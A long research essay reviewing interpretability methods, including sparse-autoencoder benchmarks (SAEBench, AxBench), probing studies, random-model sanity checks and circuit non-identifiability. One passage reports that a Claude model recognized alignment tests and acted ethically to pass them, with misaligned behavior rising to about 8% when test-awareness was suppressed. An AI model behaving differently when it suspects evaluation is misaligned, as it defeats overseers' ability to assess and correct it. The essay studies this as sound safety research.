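3. For the most important discoveries, this is nearly impossible. Ngo asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had the theory, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.
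4. Planning of this kind therefore steers people toward results whose use they can already see.

Newton and Darwin are good examples of what such planning could exclude, but they don't show that curiosity usually works better, because people remember the curious researchers who succeeded. Newton also spent years on alchemy. Comparing the two approaches would require a record of the failures as well. The examples justify doing some research without a plan, but they don't show how much.

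Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental, and that incremental work can greatly reduce the risk from AI. Ngo accepts that it might, but thinks that would depend on luck. He would rather have science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He also worries that pragmatic projects will drift from their original purpose. For example, research on stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested could make them safer, or it could turn into a way of producing evidence to persuade politicians.

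Another commenter objected that curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI and so had helped create the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that with deep learning the field put this on hold to optimize more legible metrics. If he is right, the history of AI supports both sides. Developers who pursued benchmark scores made models much more capable but didn't learn how the models work.

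### What takes the place of a metric

Neither Bau nor Ngo offers a scoring system. Scientists who lack one often look for surprising predictions. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did. In interpretability, Gao and his colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they used a circuit to predict mistakes in nested lists.

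Scientists also value simplicity. Newton, for example, explained falling objects and the orbits of planets with the same law. ARC's surprise accounting attempts to measure something close to simplicity, since every fact an explanation relies on counts against it.

A finding also gains credibility when other people can use it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives the example of induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences. The discovery of these heads led to better state space models, which process text with a running memory and do not need attention.

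Researchers can check all of these, but usually only after they have made the discovery, so the checks don't help much in deciding which project to fund. Until then, people have to judge which questions are worth asking, and they may defer too much to whoever has the best reputation.

Even Galileo was guided by more than curiosity. A reader pointed out to Bau that Galileo had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others and added a passage on the dispute over whether the Earth orbits the Sun. Another reader suggested that people become curious about a question when they see a chance of getting a definite answer. On this view, a good test can encourage curiosity as well as constrain it.

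### Were the curiosity-led findings tested?

At least some of the findings Bau cites came with measurable tests. In 2022, Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT models store facts and then edited those facts. They could easily measure whether the edited model gave the new answer. In 2024, Todd and colleagues extracted a vector representing a function, such as turning a word into its opposite, and checked whether inserting it elsewhere made the model perform that function.

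These tests show that the researchers found ways to control the models. They are weaker evidence for the accompanying explanations, because an edit can work even if the model originally stored the fact somewhere else. They also don't measure progress on Bau's larger question of what it means to think, and he doesn't say how to measure it.

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a better example of curiosity leading to a useful result. Anthropic's existing alignment tests had found no misaligned behavior, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Jack Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. When the team subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about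 8%.

The 8% was a measured result, but it would have been a bad target. Researchers who kept adjusting the vector until the model misbehaved more would have learned little about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The DeepMind team makes this point and recommends optimizing only how well the steering suppresses the model's awareness of the test. Even then, the vector might contain concepts related to misalignment and cause the bad behavior directly. The team doesn't think this happened but considers it worth checking.

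### The case that the field has had its chance

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article for the online publication AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that more than a decade of research has produced "roughly nonexistent" returns. They give five examples:

| Line of research | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization, which creates images that strongly activate a neuron | Neurons often responded to unrelated things, and images that nobody had hand-picked were hard to interpret |
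| Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered to a decision | The maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values |
| Single neurons in BERT, an early language model | A neuron's clear pattern on one dataset disappeared on another |
| A circuit in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters | The analysis took months, and the circuit did worse when the format of the task changed slightly |
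| Sparse autoencoders | They lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages |

Hendrycks and Hiscott think these failures were predictable, because a neural network is a complex system. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behavior neuron by neuron.

They also think there is a dilemma about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while people want an explanation short enough to hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph captured the model's behavior, developers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. A paragraph that left out the exceptions would miss the unusual cases where safety problems often occur.

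This argument is strong against the hope that one person could understand a whole model, but much weaker against explaining a single behavior, which may depend on only a small part of what the model has learned. The circuit for closing quotation marks, for instance, had 12 nodes, although it came from a model that OpenAI had trained to be easier to interpret.

### Starting from the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Researchers typically give a model contrasting prompts, such as ones that call for honesty and dishonesty, and look for a direction in its activations that separates them. They can then use that direction to probe or steer the model.

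Models often keep much of their behavior when researchers remove entire layers. Hendrycks and Hiscott take this to mean that the organization of the parts matters more than any part alone. They also report that representation engineering has made models more honest, more resistant to adversarial attacks, and able to unlearn knowledge with dangerous uses. Hendrycks helped develop the approach, so he has a stake in it.

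Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and Hendrycks and Hiscott even use his analogy to support their own argument. A brain scan can show which regions are active during a task, but it can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. They think a comparable view of AI would be useful and that researchers should look for it from the top down.

Later work on Sonnet 4.5 gives this view some support. The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite all the effort that had gone into them.

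However, working from the top down has the compression problem too, because a single direction for honesty is an extremely short summary that can leave out exceptions. It also requires researchers to know which concept they are looking for, while dictionaries sometimes reveal things nobody thought to look for. The two approaches are more similar than the article suggests, since a dictionary feature is usually a pattern across many neurons.

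### Is the field failing or young?

In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full time, and says they have done so for only a few years. Hendrycks and Hiscott say the research has gone on for more than a decade, but their examples include early methods for image classifiers, so part of the disagreement is about what belongs to the field.

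Ho agrees that models are complex systems, but thinks they should be easier to study than living things. Biologists have imperfect measurements, while interpretability researchers can record every activation and repeat any experiment. This is an advantage, but it also means interpretability researchers can't blame slow progress on poor data. Ho acknowledges that success isn't guaranteed. His company's business depends on interpretability, so, like Hendrycks, he isn't a neutral judge.

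Potts disputes the claim that interpretability research has had no benefits. Besides induction heads, he cites causal abstraction, which tests whether a model carries out a proposed procedure and has improved methods for steering models. The discovery of register tokens, extra tokens where a model can store intermediate results, improved image models. He adds that nearly all major innovations in AI come from studying how networks learn and behave, and he counts informal analysis as interpretability.

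Potts's specific examples are good evidence against "roughly nonexistent". But most of them improved models' performance rather than their safety, which is Hendrycks and Hiscott's main concern. His broader claim also stretches the definition so far that it would include much of the work the critics prefer.

When the DeepMind team announced its change of direction, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for doing it openly. He noted that he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, and he blamed the field's long dominance partly on a "genius worship culture" around Olah. Many readers disagreed with him. One replied that a few people do have far more impact than others, and that the community should not lose sight of this. Hendrycks's complaint is still a problem for anyone who wants to replace metrics with good judgment, because someone has to decide whose judgment is good.

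### The verdict also depends on measurements

Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the field's own signs of progress, but their best evidence is quantitative. Sparse autoencoders disappointed when compared with a baseline, the case against saliency maps comes from a controlled test, and the Chinchilla result rests on a drop in performance. They want a research program's track record to determine how much attention it gets, which is close to the DeepMind team's view.

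"Roughly nonexistent" is an incomplete measurement, though, because Hendrycks and Hiscott don't say what return would have been enough or compare interpretability's return with what other safety research achieved for the same money. They also chose five disappointing examples, just as researchers tend to publish their most successful circuits. The DeepMind team drew a milder conclusion from similar results and still recommends sparse autoencoders for finding unexpected things.

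### Exploring first and testing afterward

The DeepMind team's compromise is to explore freely for a limited time, then test the work on a task. The team advises researchers to stop every few days and ask what the main idea is, and to review the project at the end with someone who isn't working on it. Researchers who still have no task may extend the time limit once.

In a project the team supervised, for example, researchers compared a reasoning model with its base model. They found that the two models' predictions differed mainly at the starts of sentences in which the reasoning model went back over its work, such as those beginning with "Wait". The base model could also backtrack fairly well if someone supplied the "Wait". The researchers guessed that training had largely taught the reasoning model when to backtrack.

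To test this, they built a hybrid. The base model wrote the text, and the reasoning model only signaled when to backtrack. A steering vector then made the base model backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Nobody could have set this task at the start, because it depended on what the researchers had found. The result is also a decent reply to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which argues that researchers must commit either to understanding a model or to improving a metric, because here the hybrid's score tested the researchers' explanation.

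This approach lets researchers pick a test they expect to pass, because they choose it afterward. The team is aware of this weakness and notes that many steering vectors could interfere with a model's tendency to say "I don't know", so finding one proves little. It was more impressed by features that seemed to track whether the model recognized a name, because the search that found them made no reference to declining questions. Researchers could also guard against this weakness by writing down their prediction before they run the test.

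The compromise answers Ngo's objection to choosing a task in advance, but not his objection to short deadlines. Researchers would probably drop an idea that needed five years to produce its first testable prediction. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* suggests a looser rule, under which research doesn't need a careful plan for impact but should have either some empirical grounding, such as improving performance on a task, or a clear argument that it will eventually be useful. Under that rule, researchers could work for years without a task, as long as they could explain why their results should matter.

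## Do better reconstruction scores predict more useful tools?

One of the five disappointments Hendrycks and Hiscott listed was that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Their builders had hoped that dictionaries with lower reconstruction error would also be better tools. Several teams have tested this by comparing dictionaries with one another or with simpler methods. Both comparisons matter because lower error might make dictionaries steadily more useful even if prompting still works better than all of them.

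### Eight measures for 200 dictionaries

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures. Each autoencoder was trained on a middle layer of either Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Their dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 entries, with between 20 and 1,000 features active per token.

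The team compared seven designs: standard ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, gated, P-annealing and a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK. Gated autoencoders compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. P-annealing gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training so that it comes closer to counting active features.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well when reconstructions replace its activations |
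| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a feature's description to pick out texts that activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one feature, or a few, can identify a known concept such as sentiment |
| Absorption | How much of a first-letter concept has moved from its own feature into more specific ones |
| RAVEL | Whether changing some features alters one fact about a thing and leaves its other facts alone |
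| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge and spares other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading clue |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the features for one category harms only that category's probe |

For spurious correlation removal, the team trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier learned to use gender as well as profession. The team then removed the 20 features most closely tied to gender and tested the classifier on a balanced set:

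score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone − accuracy before)

If removal raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and a properly trained classifier gets 90%, the score is 0.5.

Dictionaries with better reconstruction did not reliably do better on the other measures. For instance, Gated dictionaries recovered more of the loss than p-annealed ones but had consistently worse absorption. Shi and colleagues describe a similar result from models trained on board games, where Gated dictionaries also recovered more of the loss, but p-annealed ones matched or beat them at identifying properties of the board.

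### The Matryoshka result

The Matryoshka design, which gives up some reconstruction accuracy to keep general features, is the clearest example of how the usual measure, the error-sparsity frontier, can mislead. At the largest size and with 40 to 200 active features, it recovered less of the loss than TopK and BatchTopK, so a researcher who looked only at that frontier would have rejected it. But it had the best scores on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

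The difference grew with dictionary size. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 entries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Spurious correlation removal also got worse for most designs, but generally improved for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause. If a large dictionary splits "gender" into dozens of narrow features, removing 20 of them leaves much of the concept in place. A Matryoshka dictionary keeps some general features however large it gets.

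Matryoshka was often not the best design with more than 200 active features. Its lead in removing spurious correlations also disappeared on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the relevant concepts poorly.

Two of the five wins are also open to doubt. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin audited these benchmarks and advises against using spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation at all. Both scores can fall as a dictionary trains. Chanin also built an ideal dictionary for artificial data, containing a quarter of the true directions with exactly the right strengths, and 11 of 35 trained dictionaries scored better than it on spurious correlation removal. The absorption result still favors Matryoshka, although the audit did not test that measure. Two faulty scores out of five weaken the case, but I would not say they refute it.

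### Why there is no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues do not average the eight measures to rank dictionaries, because the measures differ in scale and noise and users want different things. Any set of weights would be arbitrary and could hide the tradeoffs.

The best number of active features depends on the task. Dictionaries with fewer active features are often easier for people to understand, but those with more than 400, well above the usual range, unexpectedly scored better on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation. Someone who wants to read features should therefore choose a different dictionary from someone who wants to edit facts. The team suggests 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise, which suits a user with no particular task.

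An equal-weighted average would also depend on how many tests of each kind the team included. Four of the eight tests measure how well a dictionary separates concepts, so a design that does this well would have an advantage.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

SAEBench mostly compares dictionaries with each other, while *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares them with simpler ways of detecting a concept and of steering a model toward it. *AxBench* uses two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the published labels for Gemma Scope's features, so each one should have had a matching feature.

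A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

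| Method | Detection (chance = 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

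Difference in means is a very simple method. It takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the dictionaries on both tasks, but like them it was far behind prompting at steering.

The last two rows are the most informative for detection. Using labeled examples to choose the feature closed about 90% of the gap between the dictionaries and difference in means. The dictionaries usually contained a feature that tracked the concept, but the published label pointed to a different one. Wu and colleagues partly blame these labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. However, counting words did almost as well, so the task didn't require much knowledge of the model's internals.

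Better feature selection did not improve steering. The linear probe was excellent at detection but worse than the dictionaries at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well can still be bad for producing it.

### Ordinary probes against dictionary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions in which dictionaries should help. They expected readable features to be a good starting point for a classifier trained on little or bad data. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

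They asked whether someone who already had five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, would gain anything from a dictionary. For each dataset, this imaginary user picked the method that did best on validation data and used it on new test data. With plenty of examples, the user picked a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Dictionary probes also gave no average improvement when one answer was rare or when there were few training examples, even as few as two. With deliberately wrong labels, they did worse than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

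The team tested the probes on data unlike the training examples, using eight datasets with altered test questions. Some were in a different language, and others replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally performed better than the dictionary probe.

A feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on the same scale as AxBench's detection score. On French translations it scored 0.64, and it was inactive on the French phrase itself. A person who read the label would have expected the feature to work in both languages.

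Kantamneni and colleagues also found that a weak baseline can make dictionaries look good. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for dictionary probes that read a whole text. Kantamneni's team found that such probes beat ordinary ones on 19.6% of datasets when the ordinary probes read only the last token, but on 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also read the whole text.

The team then compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of these designs aimed to improve the error-sparsity frontier, so this is fairly direct evidence that gains on the frontier had not improved probing much.

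### Unlearning and isolating attributes

To remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology with a dictionary, researchers look for features that are often active on text about that subject and rarely active on ordinary text. When one of these features is active, they set it to a large negative value. SAEBench counts the result only if the model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy on unrelated subjects such as history and geography.

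Farrell and colleagues found that their method, which SAEBench adapts, was less effective than baselines at removing knowledge about bioweapons. In SAEBench, Gemma Scope dictionaries scored near zero on the deepest layers tested in both Gemma models. This evidence is rather limited, though, because only one of the existing question sets was worth using with Gemma 2 2B, which answered too few questions correctly on the others.

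RAVEL tests more precise control. In one example, researchers copy feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. Researchers use 7,000 labeled examples to train the selection of features, so even the dictionary method uses supervision here.

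A method that also learned its own directions from the labels scored 0.87 in SAEBench. In a separate experiment described by Shi and colleagues, a trained dictionary on Gemma 2 2B scored 0.72, while dictionaries whose directions stayed at or near their random starting values scored 0.73. So most of the score on that layer came from the supervised choice of features and other trained parts, and learning better directions had no visible benefit. An earlier study of GPT-2 small found that a dictionary's features were worse than the model's own neurons at separating facts about geography.

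### Where dictionaries won or came close

Dictionaries have beaten baselines on some tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which removing features worked better than baselines, when labeled data was scarce, at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. In another study they cite, features helped researchers find and remove bias in a classifier. The DeepMind team's example involving personal information is weaker evidence because the dictionaries' advantage disappeared on English-only data.

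Kantamneni and colleagues provide some support for Nanda's view that dictionaries are good for suggesting hypotheses. They noticed a feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When they inspected the labels, many looked wrong, and the combined vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Another feature, active mostly on punctuation, led the team to discover that the AI-written texts in a dataset ended with a period more often than the human-written ones.

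The team later found that logistic regression could have exposed both problems, so a dictionary was not the only way to find them. But the researchers found them with the dictionary first, and reproducing a discovery is easier than making it.

Steering has improved since AxBench, mainly because researchers got better at choosing features. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised steering scores by an average of 53% over the best previous selection method.

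Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. On Gemma 2 9B, features chosen this way steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline for several forums. In AxBench, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on that model, compared with under 0.2 for dictionaries and about 1.07 for prompting. So the dictionaries now steered better than difference in means, but not better than prompting.

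But Jørgensen and Hansen used an easier set of concepts. They kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, while a user usually wants a particular concept and can't swap it for one the dictionary represents well. Prompting also did better with the simpler labels. The two papers also give different accounts of how AxBench set steering strength, which affects the comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen say it used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept.

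Outside language, *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) corrected a neural network that simulates fluid flow. On its main measure, a dictionary improved one component of the velocity by 26.1%, compared with 16.0% for principal component analysis and 4.1% for the raw activations. The correction procedure was the same for all three, so the larger improvement came from the dictionary. It is unclear what this implies for language models.

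### Uncorrelated or just insufficient?

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of reconstruction error and usefulness. It tested 13 Gemma Scope dictionaries at one layer and found that neither the number of active features nor the unexplained variance consistently predicted how well steering blocked harmful requests while keeping the model useful. The authors suggest that performance depends on whether a dictionary contains directions relevant to the attack, though they still expect extremely poor reconstruction to hurt.

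Automated interpretability scores, the other common proxy, were only slightly better predictors. Across 90 dictionaries, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.30 between these scores and steering performance. This means that the dictionary with the more interpretable features in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After the team selected the best features for steering, the correlation fell to about zero.

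But there is evidence that very high error matters. The standard ReLU design recovered the least loss in SAEBench and did worse than all the others on absorption and on three tests of separating concepts. In image classification, *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) found that steering with a dictionary fitted to the kind of image in use helped on all six datasets. A general dictionary reconstructed some unfamiliar images badly, and steering with it could make classification much worse. Skipping the steering whenever error was high avoided most of this harm, so reconstruction error was a useful warning that the dictionary didn't fit.

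The relationship also depends on how researchers lower the error:

| What lowered the error | What happened to other scores |
|---|---|
| More active features | Better probes, less absorption and higher RAVEL scores, but features that were often harder to understand |
| A larger dictionary | Better automated interpretability, but more absorption in nearly every design and little change in probes |
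| Newer designs | No statistically significant improvement in probes |
| Longer training | Most of the improvement on many measures within the first tenth of training |

These results suggest that good reconstruction is insufficient for usefulness, not that the two are uncorrelated. A dictionary has to reconstruct activations reasonably well to be useful, but past that threshold, a further reduction in error is weak evidence that it will be a better tool. It may even be a worse one if the reduction comes from splitting general concepts into narrow ones. Nobody has measured where the threshold lies, and it probably differs between tasks.

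### Did the tasks favor supervised methods?

Defenders of dictionaries can argue that these tests were unfair. A dictionary learns many concepts at once without labels, whereas AxBench and the probing study choose one concept in advance and supply labeled examples of it. Nobody needs a dictionary in that situation, because fitting a direction to the examples should usually beat picking the closest direction from a fixed list.

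This only partly explains the pattern. It accounts for why dictionaries did so much better at detection once researchers used labels to choose the feature, but Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of labels and found that dictionaries had no advantage on average, even with almost none. Prompting also beat every other steering method in AxBench, though it needs only the name of the concept. The recent gains in steering came partly from adding supervision, so they narrow the gap by giving up some of what made dictionaries distinctive.

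A better experiment would vary the dictionary's error and the investigator's prior knowledge separately. Researchers could train many dictionaries on the same layer, with the same size and number of active features, and repeat each design from several random starts. They would then use each dictionary for two kinds of task on the same model. In one, the investigator knows the concept and has between zero and a thousand labeled examples. In the other, the investigator must find an unexpected behavior that someone else planted, competing with investigators who have the same budget for prompting and reading outputs.

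For steering, the researchers should also compare methods when they disturb the model equally, so that no method scores better just because it changes the model more. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) does this by matching how far each method shifts the model's output probabilities.

If reconstruction error is unrelated to usefulness, dictionaries with lower error should do no better on tasks where the investigator knows the concept or on tasks where nobody does. If low error is necessary but insufficient, results should improve as error falls to some point, then depend on other properties, such as absorption. If the existing tests mainly favored supervised methods, dictionaries should lose to those methods when the investigator knows the concept but beat them when nobody does. AuditBench comes closest to testing tasks where nobody knows the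 concept, but it compared different kinds of tools, not dictionaries with different amounts of error.

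## Can a method score well without understanding the model?

Lower reconstruction error doesn't reliably make a dictionary more useful. A more serious worry is that a dictionary, circuit or description could score well while being wrong about the model, or even when the model has learned nothing worth describing. Researchers check for this by applying a method where it should fail and seeing whether the score drops.

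### Dictionaries for models that never learned anything

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

| Version | What the model keeps from training |
|---|---|
| Trained | Everything |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | The tables that link tokens to vectors |
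| All weights random | Only the mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Before training | Nothing |
| Random tokens | All the weights, but a token gets a new random vector each time it occurs |

They expected the last version to score at chance, because a word no longer has a consistent vector. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each dictionary. Given a description and texts with some tokens marked, it then had to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature.

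On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the version with random tokens scored near chance. The trained version had a clearer advantage on the smallest model. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random weights.

A random network can score well because its activations still depend on the current token. In one untrained model, for example, a feature was active on the word "trainers", which is an easy pattern to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but in random models it did not. The dictionaries therefore captured a real difference between trained and random models that was not visible in the average score.

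Commenters in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the result, blamed the scoring. One commenter would bet strongly that features from random networks are much worse than features from real ones. Others pointed out that Anthropic had tried random weights on a one-layer model in 2023 and could make little sense of the features that responded to more than one token. Heap and colleagues dispute little of this. They claim only that a high average score isn't evidence that dictionaries have learned something from trained models, not that dictionaries learn nothing from them.

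A test with known answers can separate trained models from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe a score for how well dictionary features can reconstruct the positions of pieces in a chess game. Dictionaries scored 0.85 for a trained model and 0.01 for a random one. The test still needed a control, because dictionaries scored 0.52 in the first layer, where probes found little information about the board. That score fell to 0.01 when the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares.

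### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made part of the dictionary random. (The near-ties on automated scoring and RAVEL mentioned earlier come from their experiments.) They used three controls:

- With a frozen decoder, each feature has a fixed random direction, and training only adjusts when the feature is active.
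- With a frozen encoder, a fixed random projection decides what activates each feature, and training only adjusts its threshold and direction.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

These are the results for one design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using the better of two random starts for each frozen control:

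| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing one fact (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on detection, so the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, almost any concept will match some of them by chance. They conclude that the usual measures can't establish that a dictionary has found meaningful features, but they present this as a criticism of the measures, not of dictionaries.

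That conclusion seems right, but it would be an exaggeration to say that random dictionaries do as well as trained ones. No single control matched the trained dictionary on every measure. Across two models and several designs, the trained dictionaries did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

The soft-frozen directions are also not completely random. The minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough for a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a new direction learned in training. When the team raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the detection score from 0.66 to 0.64. The extra freedom to turn therefore explains some, but not most, of the result.

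The editing scores also need care because half of the RAVEL score comes from leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On a later layer of the same model, the trained dictionaries and all the controls scored between 0.49 and 0.51 because none of them could do the task.

Learned features matter for some purposes. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses active features to match items such as statements in formal mathematics, and compares a trained dictionary with a random one of the same size and sparsity. The trained dictionary did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random one did worse than the model's plain activations.

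### Two circuits, one behavior

A method can also fail because several explanations fit equally well. Suppose a network has to say whether exactly one of two switches is on, and it has four internal units:

| Switch A | Switch B | P: at least one on | Q: not both on | R: only A on | S: only B on | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Off | On | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
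| On | Off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| On | On | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The network answers "yes" if P and Q are both active, or if either R or S is active. One researcher sets R and S to zero, finds that the network still gets every answer right, and reports that it checks that at least one switch is on and then checks that they aren't both on. Another sets P and Q to zero, finds the same accuracy, and reports that the network looks for each acceptable case separately.

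Both circuits are 100% faithful, and both are minimal because removing either unit from either circuit causes mistakes. Yet they share no units and describe different algorithms. A completeness test would expose the problem, since removing either circuit leaves the full network working. In a large model, a search may stop at the first circuit that scores well. Drori's repeated searches on one small model found circuits that relied on different people's genders to choose the same pronoun.

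Some rival explanations cannot be distinguished by any experiment. For example, a unit that is active only when both its inputs are active is an AND gate if activity means "true" and an OR gate if activity means "false". This ambiguity is harmless because both readings predict the same behavior under every intervention. Rival explanations are a problem when they predict the same results for every test so far but different results for a case nobody has tried.

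Statisticians call a problem non-identifiable when the data can't determine which of several solutions is right. *Methodological disaster zone* (Potts, 2026), a set of notes on interpretability methods, explains why dictionaries have this problem even with perfect reconstruction. A dictionary can represent a concept with one feature of strength 1, or with two features of strength 0.5 that point the same way. The reconstruction is the same, and so is the sum of strengths that the standard training loss penalizes.

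In practice, a dictionary may learn features that are nothing like the true ones. Korznikov and colleagues ran the artificial-data experiment in which one design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the true directions. When they made some features much rarer than others, as happens in real models, TopK recovered only 43%. Three other designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent features, while still explaining 71% of the variance.

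### Do the same features come back?

On a real model, researchers can train a dictionary twice and compare the results, since they can't compare it with the true features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two runs with the same data and settings but different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other random choices. The researcher pairs each feature in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in the other, then checks whether the pairs have similar directions and are active on the same inputs.

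Good reconstruction doesn't ensure that a method finds the same features each time it is trained. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares several designs on an image model, with about 32 active features. All of them explained 93% to 96% of the variance, but a score for how well the features from two runs matched ranged from 0.67 to 0.88. Matryoshka, the least consistent design, had the best scores on five of SAEBench's eight measures.

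Larger dictionaries don't solve the problem either. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second run. In their largest transcoder, which had a million features, 22,000 did. In their TopK transcoders, many of the features that didn't resemble single neurons had stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, so it isn't surprising that a different start gave different features. In a JumpReLU transcoder, though, most of the features still in use had moved far from where they started.

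One possible defense is that two different dictionaries could both be accurate, just as two maps can use different coordinates. This may be fine for someone browsing features for ideas, but it is less reassuring if a developer says a model is safe because its "deception" feature was inactive. A second dictionary might have no such feature, or might have one that was active. Such a claim should hold up across dictionaries from several training runs.

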